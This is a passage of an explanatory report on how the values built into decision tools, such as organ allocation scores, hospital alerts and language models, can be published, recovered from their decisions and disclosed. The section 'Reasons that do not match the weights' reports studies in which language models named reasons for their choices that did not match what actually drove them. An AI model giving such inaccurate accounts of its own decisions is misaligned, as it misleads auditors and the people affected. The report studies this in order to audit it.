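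The models answered these questions with ordinary prompting and with several versions of AHP. In one version, a single long instruction described the whole method. In another, the model chose criteria, weighted them and then scored the possible answers in a three-step conversation. The remaining versions divided the work among several agents, and either the researchers or a coordinating model assigned their roles. The table gives the share of correct answers.

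| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 68.3% | 68.3% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Single AHP instruction | 66.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Three-step conversation | 43.3% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Agents, roles set by researchers | 36.7% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| Agents, roles set by a model | not tested | not tested | 65.0% | 81.7% |

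Han and colleagues conclude that their method significantly improves agreement with experts. That holds for two of the four versions with GPT-4o-mini, but the other three models did worse with every version tested on them. The largest gain, from 73.3% to 81.7%, is five more correct answers out of 60. All four models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so current models may well follow the method better.

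Another of their results matters more for checking a tool's values. They asked a separate model which version's criteria were closest to the students' own. For GPT-4o-mini, it picked the three-step conversation for 40 of 75 questions and the single instruction for only 13, yet the single instruction produced more correct answers. The more sensible-looking criteria did not come with better decisions. A language model's list of weights gives people something to dispute, but it does not prove that those weights produced the answer. Most of the legal questions have a correct answer, so the test could not show whether a model would weigh competing aims as a particular organisation wants.

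### The US lung allocation score

American transplant policy is an unusually well-documented case of public weights. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the order in which patients receive offers of donor lungs. Until 2023 it sorted them into 36 classes, partly by distance from the donor, and ranked them within each class. Miller and Alcorn (2021) explain in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* that a much sicker patient 251 nautical miles away could not move ahead of one 249 miles away with a better-matched blood type. Nobody had chosen a weight for distance, but an analysis of the old rankings estimated its weight at 81% for lungs from adult donors, compared with 10% for medical priority.

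The network's lung committee wanted a single score with weights that people had considered. In 2020, it invited patients, professionals and the public to take part in an AHP exercise, and 196 people did. They favoured giving about 25% of the score each to survival on the waiting list and survival after the transplant, 20% to being a child, about 12% to having once donated an organ, and 10% to efficient placement, which depends on distance. Participants from organ recovery organisations gave efficiency more weight than others did, so a different mix of volunteers might have produced different results. Committee members also discussed their own comparisons and then repeated the exercise (OPTN, 2020).

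Simulations then showed the effects of different weights. With 10% on efficiency and equal weights on survival on the waiting list and survival after the transplant, simulated waiting list deaths fell from 435 to 260, but the median distance between donor and recipient rose from 195 to 353 nautical miles. With 20% on efficiency, there were 280 deaths and the median distance was 236 nautical miles. Giving waiting list survival twice the weight of post-transplant survival would have reduced waiting list deaths to 231 at the 10% setting. The committee kept the two weights equal because that gave the best combined survival before and after the transplant.

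The committee adjusted the public's weights. It gave past organ donors 5% instead of 12%, reasoning that they very rarely need new lungs and that extra points for them would have to come from someone else. It also gave blood type only 5%, because researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that a weight above 10% risked disadvantaging patients with types A and AB. Miller and Alcorn set out these reasons alongside the objections from a public consultation. Some respondents wanted survival after the transplant to count for less because it is harder to predict. The committee kept the equal weights and promised to monitor the results.

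The board approved the score in December 2021, and it took effect on 9 March 2023, according to the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network. The table shows the original and current weights, from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025).

| What earns points | Maximum from March 2023 | Maximum since 7 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
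| Low expected survival on the waiting list | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival after transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Hard-to-match blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height that rules out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Being under 18 when joining the list | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Efficient placement | 10 | 15 |

The scales behind these maximums also contain value judgements. Points for survival after the transplant rise in a straight line, because the committee considered each extra day of life equally valuable. Points for urgency rise along a curve. A candidate who would probably die within a day gets nearly all of them, but one who can expect to live for half of the coming year gets only a sixth, instead of the half that a straight line would give. The committee reasoned that losing a day takes away a quarter of the remaining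 chances of someone with four days to live, but only a hundredth of the chances of someone with a hundred days.

The formulas also show exchange rates that few people would have stated on their own. Each year of expected survival after the transplant, up to five years, earns a fifth of the points for that item. Having donated an organ counts for as much as one more year of expected survival, and being under 18 counts for as much as four. People may think these rates are too high or too low, but they can see them and argue about them.

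### How the weights changed

The simulations had suggested that 5% was about right for blood type, but the network changed the blood type points within seven months to improve access for patients with type O. A second problem was that organ recovery organisations were increasingly offering lungs out of the official order. HRSA documented that this increase coincided with the introduction of the new score. In October 2025, the network's board asked the lung committee to consider changes.

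One proposal was to give distance more influence, so that fewer distant hospitals would appear near the top of each list. According to its minutes (OPTN, 2025), the committee considered three ways of doing this. In the simulations, the option with a 15% weight on efficiency shortened the median journey by about 100 nautical miles and reduced the number of transplant centres among the first 25 places from 16 to 14. It also slightly increased deaths on the waiting list, though within the margin of error. On 17 November 2025, 12 members recommended leaving the score alone and monitoring the problem, which had recently been improving. When the vice chair asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on acting, nine picked the 15% option and three abstained.

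Three days later, the board adopted that fallback as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2 (board minutes, OPTN 2025). The change expires after twelve months unless the board makes it permanent.

The weights alone give a poor idea of how much changed, because the board also replaced the distance scale. Under the old formulas, a candidate 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.3 points fewer than one 400 miles away. Under the new formula, the difference is 9 points. Those extra 600 miles used to count against a candidate as much as a drop of about three months in expected survival after the transplant, and now count as much as a drop of nearly two years. The public comment page for OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the weights and mentions a new scale, but readers must open the full proposal to find the formula.

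### Recording reasons as well as numbers

A value register shows why a team chose its weights, which a table of weights alone does not. IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, describes the register as part of a process for dealing with ethical concerns during system design. The team works out whom the system will affect, asks those people what they hope for and fear from it, ranks the values at stake, and turns the important ones into requirements that engineers can design for. The register lists the values, their priorities and their links to those requirements.

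The Duke hospital alert, for example, stays silent for six hours after paging staff. A register for it might list both patient safety and protecting staff from needless alarms, and give the silence as the team's way of balancing them. A nurse who thought six hours too long could then find out what the silence was for and propose something better. The standard governs the process but leaves the choice of priorities largely to the team, so a complete register can still contain priorities that many people would reject.

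An assurance case goes further, because its writers have to argue that the system meets a goal. Companies in industries such as aviation and nuclear power use these structured arguments to show regulators that a system is safe, and Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, adapt the method to ethical goals such as fairness. The case's writers state a goal and the context in which it applies, choose a strategy for supporting it, break the goal down into narrower claims and attach evidence to each.

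Suppose the transplant network wanted to show that its lung score promotes health equity. That goal is too broad to test, so the case might start with a narrower one: that short candidates, whose bodies suit fewer donor lungs, have a fair chance of a transplant. The writers would need to define a fair chance, perhaps as a transplant rate close to that of taller candidates. They could then make three claims:

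- The score gives short candidates extra points because fewer donors suit them.
- Those points bring their transplant rate close to everyone else's.
- The network would notice if their access got worse.

The published formula supports the first claim. The network's monitoring plan helps with the third, because it tracks transplants and removals from the waiting list by height. However, a representative of the national transplant registry warned that deaths on the list are too rare to reveal small changes quickly. The second claim fails because, in the simulations the committee saw in November 2025, the shortest candidates consistently had lower transplant rates, and the proposed changes risked lowering them slightly further. The registry's representative added that this problem disproportionately affects women. A reader of such a case would see that the network had not yet met its goal.

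The result depends heavily on how the writers define a fair chance, however. If they had defined it as receiving extra points for height, the same evidence would have supported the goal. A maker that writes its own case has a reason to prefer a definition that is easier to meet. Burr and Leslie want the people a system affects to help build the case, partly to prevent "ethics washing", the use of ethical language as a substitute for ethical conduct. They also want the work to start during design, and criticise audits and similar checks for coming too late to influence how developers build a system.

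### Tacit judgement and false precision

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that we know more than we can tell, and this seems true of much professional skill. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse before she can explain why. If a committee asks her for weights, she may offer numbers that have little to do with how she decides. The law students' exercise gives this worry some support. A specialist in the method had trained them, but Han and colleagues still discarded 12 of the 20 sets of judgements because the criteria were invalid or the comparisons inconsistent. Perhaps the students had no coherent weights to report, or perhaps the method is hard to use.

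Stated weights can also look more exact than the judgements behind them. The network calculates lung scores to four decimal places, so a patient can miss an offer by a ten-thousandth of a point. Its comment page gives the weight for waiting list survival as 23.6111. The board arrived at that number by raising the weight for efficiency from 10 to 15 and reducing the other weights in proportion, which changed 25 to 23.6111 (25 × 85/90). AHP has a similar weakness, because it treats "strongly" more important as a ratio of five to one, whether or not the person making the judgement would have chosen that number.

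These are good reasons to leave room for exceptions. If a patient's score seems wrong, a transplant hospital can ask a review board of clinicians to award more points for anything except efficient placement. The objection is a much less convincing reason to leave a tool's weights unstated. A nurse can act on a hunch, but software that ranks patients by a score already uses numbers or rules, and these are just as crude when they are hidden.

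Because the lung score's weights are visible, people can also say exactly what they oppose. The old system gave distance enormous influence, but the network had never examined its weights in that form. When the board raised the weight on efficiency to 15%, the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT, 2026) argued that out-of-order offers of lungs had already returned to their earlier level and that the board had acted before seeing further modelling its own committee had requested. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, reported that nearly 350 people had used its website to send comments. Another commenter wanted past donors to get more than 4.7 points.

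Some of the criticism was mistaken. One commenter believed that the board had taken all five points from patients with biological disadvantages, but the published table shows that the items for those patients lost less than one point and other items lost the rest. This mistake is easy to correct because the weights are public.

People can dispute a weight without being able to change it. The board overrode its specialists, and the formal public comment period came after the new weights had taken effect. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the early evidence, reports higher transplant rates and fewer deaths on the waiting list under the original score. Objectors can cite those results, but the board does not have to agree.

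False precision is easier to deal with when the weights are public, because people can test how much the ranking depends on them. The network published an interactive tool that let anyone change parts of the proposed score and see how sample rankings shifted. A hospital could do the same for patients X and Y. If its committee can agree only that urgency deserves a weight between 0.5 and 0.6, it has not decided who goes first, because their order reverses at 0.56. The tool could then report a tie and leave the choice to a clinician who has met both patients.

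## Can unstated values be recovered from a tool's decisions?

Policy capturing means estimating from past decisions how much weight the decider gave to each factor. Analysts used the old American lung rankings in this way to work out the weight given to distance. A hospital can do the same with a tool whose maker keeps the weights private, or with a language model, which has no table of weights to publish. It can also study the decisions of its own staff, who may never have agreed on any weights.

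### From decisions to weights

The method comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who pictured judgement as looking at the world through a lens of cues. A doctor cannot see whether a patient will recover. She sees a pulse, an age and a scan, and combines them. Later psychologists turned this lens model into an equation:

J = β₀ + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + βₙCₙ

J is the judgement, each C is a cue, and each β is the weight on that cue. The constant β₀ sets how readily the decider says yes in general. A researcher collects past decisions and records the cues in each case. The cues then have to be put on a common scale, since a weight per year of age is hard to compare with a weight per euro of income. Finally, the researcher runs a regression to find the weights that best reproduce the decisions.

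Psychologists used the equation to ask whether people relied on the cues that really predicted the outcome, but it can also compare two deciders. An earlier study of depression treatment set official guidelines beside individual doctors' prescribing. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, put an organisation's past decisions in place of the guidelines and a language model in place of the doctor. They measured how close the two sets of weights were by their cosine:

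cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies each weight in one set by the matching weight in the other and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two sets. A set's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The result is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose a hospital's past decisions about intensive care beds give weights of 2 for urgency, 1 for expected benefit and 0 for age. One tool has weights of 1, 2 and 0. The products of the corresponding weights add up to 4 and both sets of weights have length √5, so their cosine similarity is 4/5, or 0.80. A second tool has weights of 2, 1 and −2, so it differs from the hospital only in giving older patients lower priority. The products add up to 5 and the lengths are √5 and 3, so the similarity is about 0.75.

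The two tools look about equally close to the hospital, although one balances urgency against benefit differently and the other penalises old age. The hospital would have to read the weights to notice this distinction. The cosine also leaves out the constant, so a tool could admit twice as many patients as the hospital and still score 1. For a deterioration alert, the cosine would not reflect the alert threshold.

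### Ten language models and a court

Weller and Barkett first tried the method on 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights about Article 6, the right to a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, coded each case for 45 yes-or-no features, such as delay and access to a lawyer. Weller and Barkett then used a regression on the court's decisions to estimate how much weight the court gave each feature. Ten models decided the same cases with no guidance on how to weigh the features.

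| Model | Company | Similarity to the court's weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | 0.844 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 0.842 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 0.824 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.750 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | Google | 0.710 |
| Minimax M2.7 | MiniMax | 0.592 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | DeepSeek | 0.062 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | −0.057 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | OpenAI | −0.211 |

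The models at the top and bottom of the table come from the same company. Neither price nor general benchmark results predicted a model's place, so an organisation could not have guessed the order from the models' reputations. GPT-5.4-mini may have had an advantage because it had also coded the cases, but two other models came almost as close. Models whose weights were closer to the court's also reached the court's verdict more often (correlation 0.85).

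In a second round, the researchers told each model which features the court's past decisions treated as strong, moderate or weak indicators. Eight of the ten models moved closer to the court, three by a statistically significant amount. GPT-5.4-nano rose from −0.211 to 0.695, Claude Haiku 4.5 from −0.057 to 0.625 and Minimax M2.7 from 0.592 to 0.768. The models that were already close had little room to improve. These instructions were a summary of inferred weights, which is simpler to follow than a written policy with definitions and exceptions.

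The researchers also showed each model how its weights had differed from the court's and asked it to correct itself, which was less reliable. Six models improved, and Claude Haiku gained even more than before, but Grok, which had started as one of the closest, lost 0.346.

### A past policy that a bank should not copy

The second test used a well-known set of 1,000 German consumer credit records, each rated a good or bad risk. Weller and Barkett treated the ratings as the bank's past decisions. They ran five of the ten models and compared results on 600 cases, half rated good and half rated bad.

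| Model | Similarity to the bank's weights | Ratings that matched | Share of applicants rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.057 | 53.5% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.025 | 52.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.033 | 48.3% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.043 | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.246 | 44.2% | 50.5% |

None of the models did much better than tossing a coin. DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini have nearly the same cosine similarity score, but one would reject almost every applicant and the other would accept two in three. The score does not reflect this difference, which would matter more to an applicant than any other in the table.

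All five models moved slightly towards the bank when they were told its weights, but none got above 0.21. The bank gave some weight to attributes that discrimination law now protects. Personal status and sex had a relative weight of 0.16 and being a foreign worker 0.13, about as much as housing or length of employment. These figures measure how much each attribute counted, but they don't show whom it favoured.

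After the instructions, the models adopted the parts of the policy that a bank could defend today, but not the rest. They gave much more weight to ordinary financial factors. On average, the weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and the weight on the length of the loan rose from 0.06 to 0.18. The weight on personal status and sex hardly changed (0.08 to 0.07), and the weight on being a foreign worker fell in four models and stayed level in the fifth.

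Weller and Barkett think the models may have refused to discriminate, but they also say that the models may be unable to adopt an arbitrary policy, whatever its ethics, or that a prompt may contain too little of what the bank's staff knew. The models were so bad at the task that it is hard to tell which explanation is right. Some of the fall may be arithmetic, because the weights are relative and a larger share for the checking account leaves less for the other factors. That would not explain why the models' weight on sex, which started well below the bank's, failed to move towards it.

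A bank should not want a similarity of 1 here, because a model that matched the old weights perfectly would reproduce whatever the old credit officers thought about women and foreigners. Weller and Barkett therefore suggest two uses for the method. Where the organisation still endorses its past policy, as with the court, the similarity score shows how much a model has to change to match it. Where it doesn't, the weights are useful for an audit because they show what the model and the organisation each relied on.

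The organisation then has to choose a target, such as its past practice, its stated commitments or current law, because the regression does not determine which to use. Even an organisation with nothing shameful in its records has to make this choice, since its past decisions include some that staff made when they were tired or short of beds, and some that followed rules it has since dropped.

### What a regression can miss

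It is hard to separate the effects of factors that rise and fall together. Older applicants, for example, have usually been in their jobs longer. If a bank's records contain few young people with long service, a regression gives little evidence of whether the bank cared about age or length of employment. Weller and Barkett used a form of regression that limits extreme weights, which makes the estimates steadier but tends to spread the weight over both factors. A preference about age could then look like a reasonable interest in stable employment.

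The equation also assumes that every factor adds to or subtracts from a total, so it misrepresents absolute rules such as the one about penicillin and allergies. A regression on a hospital's records would give allergy an ordinary weight. It would also miss any factor that nobody recorded, and any rule that depends on a combination of factors, such as counting age only when a patient also has kidney disease, unless the researcher included that combination.

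The regressions can also fit the original decisions poorly. The one fitted to the court's decisions would correctly rank a case with a violation against one without 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 78% for the bank and 91% to 94% for the five language models on the credit cases. The models' policies were therefore easier to recover than the bank's, and some of the distance between them may come from imprecise estimates of the bank's policy. An organisation could check for this by randomly splitting its past decisions in half and comparing the weights from each half. If the similarity between the halves is only 0.7, the organisation can hardly expect a tool's weights to be closer to its own.

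A regression also needs records of decisions rather than results. If it is fitted to data on which borrowers repaid, its weights show what predicts repayment, not what the lender values. If the German ratings partly reflect who repaid, the "policy" in the second test mixes the bank's values with facts about which borrowers default.

### Writing the cases on purpose

Researchers can give software invented cases and change one detail at a time, which they can't do with a committee's archive. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) did this in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* with 12 language models, running seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. In these cases, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no harmful habits, while patient B drank heavily, took drugs or smoked, but has since stopped. The model can give the kidney to A, give it to B or choose at random. Because the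 patients are otherwise alike, the answer shows how much the habit counts.

In an earlier study, 67.6% of human participants gave the kidney to patient A, 3.2% gave it to patient B, and the rest left the decision to chance. Most of the models left it to chance nearly every time, but Llama-4-Scout almost always chose A, and GPT-5.4-mini chose B about a fifth of the time. Models using extended reasoning chose A in 9.4% of responses, compared with 24.7% for the others.

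In a related set of cases, the models rated patients like B 4.43 out of 5 on responsibility for their behaviour, almost the same as the human average of 4.42. A hospital that tested a model only with questions about responsibility would therefore wrongly expect it to favour patient A. A question about fairness would have been a better guide, because the models gave 5.6 out of 7 to the statement that deciding by past behaviour was unfair, compared with 3.9 for the human participants.

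The models' choices also depended more than people's did on what patient B had known. Among models without extended reasoning, the share choosing patient A fell from 37.4% when B had known the risks to 12.6% when B had no way of knowing them, while the human answers barely changed.

These findings don't show that the models are wrong. Hosseini and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on whether past behaviour should affect who gets an organ, and their human participants were mostly Western and educated. A hospital whose policy ignores past drinking might be content with these models, but one whose policy counts it would have a tool whose decisions conflicted with that policy without making this apparent.

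Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, covered a wider range of values with 208 short dilemmas about patients with rare diseases. GPT-4.1 drafted them, and six reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds checked that they were realistic. Each dilemma offered two defensible actions, each serving a different one of four values: the patient's own choice, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, or justice in sharing resources. Eleven models saw only the story and answered A or B. All favoured justice, choosing it in 57% to 70% of the dilemmas that offered it.

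The researchers then divided justice into kinds and found that the models mostly chose equal distribution, and less often priority for the patients in greatest need. But they defined equality in terms of whether a very expensive therapy, at perhaps $2 million a year, is justifiable when it uses up a disproportionate share of the budget. A model that picks this option may be avoiding high spending on one person rather than favouring equal shares. A hospital would want to know which, because the two kinds of model would give different advice about a cheap but scarce treatment.

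The choices also varied with who was making the decision in the story. In the three GPT models that Zhao and colleagues analysed for this effect, the odds of choosing the patient's autonomy were 5.7 times as high with an individual deciding as with a committee, and 3.7 times as high with a medical team. The odds of choosing the patient's benefit were about four times as high with an individual. Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias and worry that such tools would reinforce existing power structures.

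That may be true, but the study's design cannot establish it. The researchers identified the decision-maker from each finished story instead of varying the decision-maker within one dilemma, and nearly all the stories about justice involved a committee (324 of the 357 responses in this part of the analysis). Committee stories therefore probably involved a choice between autonomy and justice more often, and justice is the value the models favour anyway. A hospital could test this more cleanly in an afternoon by replacing "the ethics committee" with "her doctor" in the same case and checking whether the answer changes.

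### Reasons that do not match the weights

It would be simpler to ask a language model what mattered most in its decision. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested how far such answers can be trusted. They gave pairs of options to models from four families. One pair, for example, was two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, with neither drug better on all four. The model had to pick one option and name the attribute that had mattered most.

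The researchers fitted weights for each model using its choices on 400 such problems in each subject area, then predicted its choices on 100 new ones. The weights also show the main reason for each choice. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.8, and the first drug is one level worse on efficacy but two levels better on safety. Efficacy contributes −1.2 and safety +1.6, so the model is predicted to choose the first drug. The main reason is safety, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

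The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the attribute the model named matched the top attribute under those weights only 61.0% of the time. Some of these mismatches are close calls, where two attributes contributed almost equally and either would be a fair answer. The mismatch rate was 42% in the quarter of cases with the narrowest gap between the top two attributes and 11% in the quarter with the widest gap.

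To compare the fitted weights with the model's stated reasons, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the two disagreed and removed one attribute at a time from the description. Removing the attribute identified by the weights changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. The stated reasons were somewhat informative, but the weights were a better guide to what the model would do. The models were mostly small and the problems were artificial, so the gap may differ in a real tool.

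Weller and Barkett found the same thing in the credit cases. Claude Haiku labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of its decisions, but the weights recovered from those decisions gave it a modest role. Here the stated reasons made the model look more discriminatory than it was. With another model or attribute, they could easily make a model look less discriminatory than it is, and a bank that audited only the stated reasons would not detect the error.

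### The UK liver score

Even a published score can favour people whom nobody meant to favour. Since March 2018, the UK has offered most livers from donors who die of brain injury according to a Transplant Benefit Score. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the health service considered three ways to set priorities: by who was sickest, who would live longest with the new liver, or who would gain the most extra life from it. It chose the third.

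According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. One statistical model predicts how long the patient would survive on the waiting list, another predicts how long they would survive after a transplant, and the score is the difference. Both predictions stop at five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers chose that period because longer records were not readily available.

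The limit has a large effect on younger patients. A 30-year-old might well live for decades with a new liver, but the score counts only the first five years. When researchers applied the score to 1,808 patients from the Edinburgh transplant unit, those aged 60 or over had a median predicted survival of 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 days with one, while those aged 25 to 49 had medians of 861 and 1,573 days. The median benefit was 1,317 days for the older group and 706 for the younger, although standard measures of how ill they were showed no difference.

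Narayanan and colleagues explain that the limit also undermines the goal the health service chose. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so predicted survival with a new liver is nearly the same for everyone. Patients differ mostly in how soon they would die without one, so the scheme was ranking them largely by need, even though it officially ranks them by benefit.

A patient group had warned about the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began, but doctors and patients still had trouble seeing its effects. Narayanan and colleagues retell the *Financial Times*'s account of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and when she asked the health service for an explanation, she was told more than once that she would not understand. She eventually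 found a website, built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team, where anyone could enter a patient's details and see the score. By trying different values, she could see how her age affected her chances.

A second fault would have been hard to find even with the formula. The score predicted that patients with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than otherwise identical patients without cancer, and for about three years it rarely offered them livers. It used separate regressions for the two groups, with data from different sources. Each set of weights could look sensible, and the error became apparent only when someone ran the same imaginary patient through both. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (*The Lancet*, 2023), Attia, Rowe and colleagues argued for algorithms that patients and clinicians can readily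 understand. Publishing weights helps, as it did with the American lung score, but people also need to be able to run test cases through the tool.

Deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, and patients did no worse after their transplants. The longer-term results are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, reported in its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) that between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined. Before the scheme, the figure was 10% to 11%.

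The same review records two changes to the score. In October 2022, new estimates replaced the old ones, a change that Narayanan and colleagues describe as the correction for cancer patients. The second change shows that people can decide not to use a weight that the data support. In May 2023, after a discussion among the scheme's advisers, the weight for being in hospital was set to zero in the models for patients without cancer, although the regression had found that factor statistically significant. The five-year limit stayed in place through both changes.

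A committee has since reviewed the whole scheme. Its draft report recommended that age should no longer enter the score as an unadjusted factor, according to *NLOS*, a response from PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease often diagnosed in young adults. The draft also proposed a right of appeal and a score that centres on need and includes quality of life. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) asks for more weight on the years of life beyond the fifth. This would address the cause of the problem, which is that a score measuring benefit over five years ignores most of what a young patient stands to gain. Removing age from the formula would not change that by itself.

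For now, some younger patients depend on livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. The scheme does not cover these livers, and doctors at each transplant centre choose who gets them. PSC Support says some doctors have used this freedom to help patients whom the score disadvantages, and it wants the arrangement to continue until a new score has proved fair.

In December 2025, Manas (2025), the medical director for transplantation, announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead on putting it into practice. Rowe co-wrote the letter to *The Lancet*. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, a 2026 paper, still describes the benefit score as the way the country offers these livers. The draft report also called for a tool that would let patients and doctors calculate the scores themselves. Meredith had to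 use an outsider's website to do this.

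## What must makers disclose, and who reads it?

Recovering a tool's values from its decisions takes data and skill that many hospitals do not have. A government can instead require the maker to describe the tool. Since January 2025, the United States has required makers of certified hospital records systems to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026, partly because the government concluded that clinicians were hardly reading the disclosures.

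### What the American cards contained

The requirement came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal health department's certification programme for records software. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all American hospitals use certified products. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), the rule known as HTI-1, was meant to let users see how makers had designed, trained and evaluated their predictive tools, including whether they had tested them for fairness.

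ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists all 31 facts, which ONC calls source attributes. Many people call the whole set a model card. Several of the attributes can reveal value judgements.

| What the maker had to describe | What a reader could learn about its values |
|---|---|
| Who funded the tool's development | Whose interests may have influenced it |
| What the tool's output measures | What the maker chose to predict |
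| Intended use, patients and users | Whom the maker wanted to help |
| Role in the decision (for example, whether it informs or replaces clinical management) | How much judgement the maker leaves to staff |
| Known risks and unsuitable uses | Which harms the maker thought worth a warning |
| Rules for including patients in the training data | Whose outcomes the model learned from |
| Use of race, sex, date of birth and similar facts | Which personal characteristics can affect the score |
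| Approach to fairness and bias | What the maker means by fair |

A well-known failure shows how a reader might use such a card. A 2019 study in *Science* examined software that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, a case the California Department of Justice (2026) describes in a letter to the federal government. The software used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the software underestimated how ill they were. A careful reader would have learned from a card that the tool predicted costs, although it was meant to find the patients with the greatest needs. The entry on race might have been falsely reassuring, because the software did not use race as an input.

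The list leaves out the most important judgement in an alert, which is how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. Makers don't have to disclose the score at which a tool alerts, why they chose that score, or how many false alarms they consider acceptable for each true one. They also don't have to give the weights or explain why they chose one outcome over another. They must report measures of validity, but these show how often a tool is wrong, not which kind of error the maker preferred. A complete card for a deterioration index might not show whether its maker considered a missed case four times or forty times as bad as a needless check.

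Makers could also mark 11 of the 31 attributes as unavailable, including all the details of external testing, any studies of whether the tool reduced deaths or other harms, and the schedule for updating it. They did have to report fairness in their own test data. That was a real improvement on the Epic index, for which Byrd and colleagues had found no information about fairness.

### Editing the card but not the tool

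HTI-1 also required the software to let authorised users record and change source attributes. The requirement covered only the tool's description, not how the tool worked. If a hospital changed the intended patients on a card from all adults to adults under 80, the tool would still score 85-year-olds as before.

ONC's criterion also required that authorised staff be able to activate tools and configure them by role, but it did not require the software to let them change a threshold or a weight. Epic does let hospitals change its alert thresholds, but that was the company's choice.

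The software also had to let hospitals add their own attributes. Stanford, for example, could have recorded on the card that its alert goes off at 65, who chose that number, and why. This would have filled the largest gap in the list, and anyone reviewing the alert years later would have known what the number was for. However, the rule did not require hospitals to do this. For tools that a hospital had built itself or bought elsewhere, the records software had to provide a place for the attributes, but nobody had to fill it in.

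The feedback rule required that users be able to comment on alerts based on published evidence, such as a reminder taken from a clinical guideline. The hospital could then export each comment with the action taken, the user, the date and the location. The requirement did not extend to predictive tools, so a nurse who disagreed with a deterioration alert had no guaranteed way to say so. Yet hospitals need feedback on predictions more than on guideline reminders, because they can look up the guideline.

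### Why the requirement is ending

In December 2025, less than a year after the cards became compulsory, the health department proposed dropping them. It released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, the rule removes the source attributes and ends makers' duties to keep them up to date and to analyse and reduce each tool's risks. The rule takes effect on 28 December, with a few provisions following on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice to Congress from the Government Accountability Office.

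The department first proposed removing 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, but the final rule removes 14 and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The department dropped many of its proposed changes but kept its plan for the cards.

The California Department of Justice lists four reasons given in the proposal: most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards, the expected benefits had not appeared, competing technology companies did not have to produce cards, and removing the burden would encourage innovation. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the final rule, reports that the federal health department also considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

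The complaint about competitors is fair, because a company that sold a predictive tool as part of certified records software had to produce a card, while a rival selling a similar tool separately did not. But that difference could equally justify extending the duty to the rival. The department's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers all of HTI-5, so it does not show what the cards cost.

ONC argues in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that lighter certification will bring in more competitors and give hospitals and doctors more choice. More choice is welcome, but a hospital also needs to be able to compare the products, and a standard card makes that easier.

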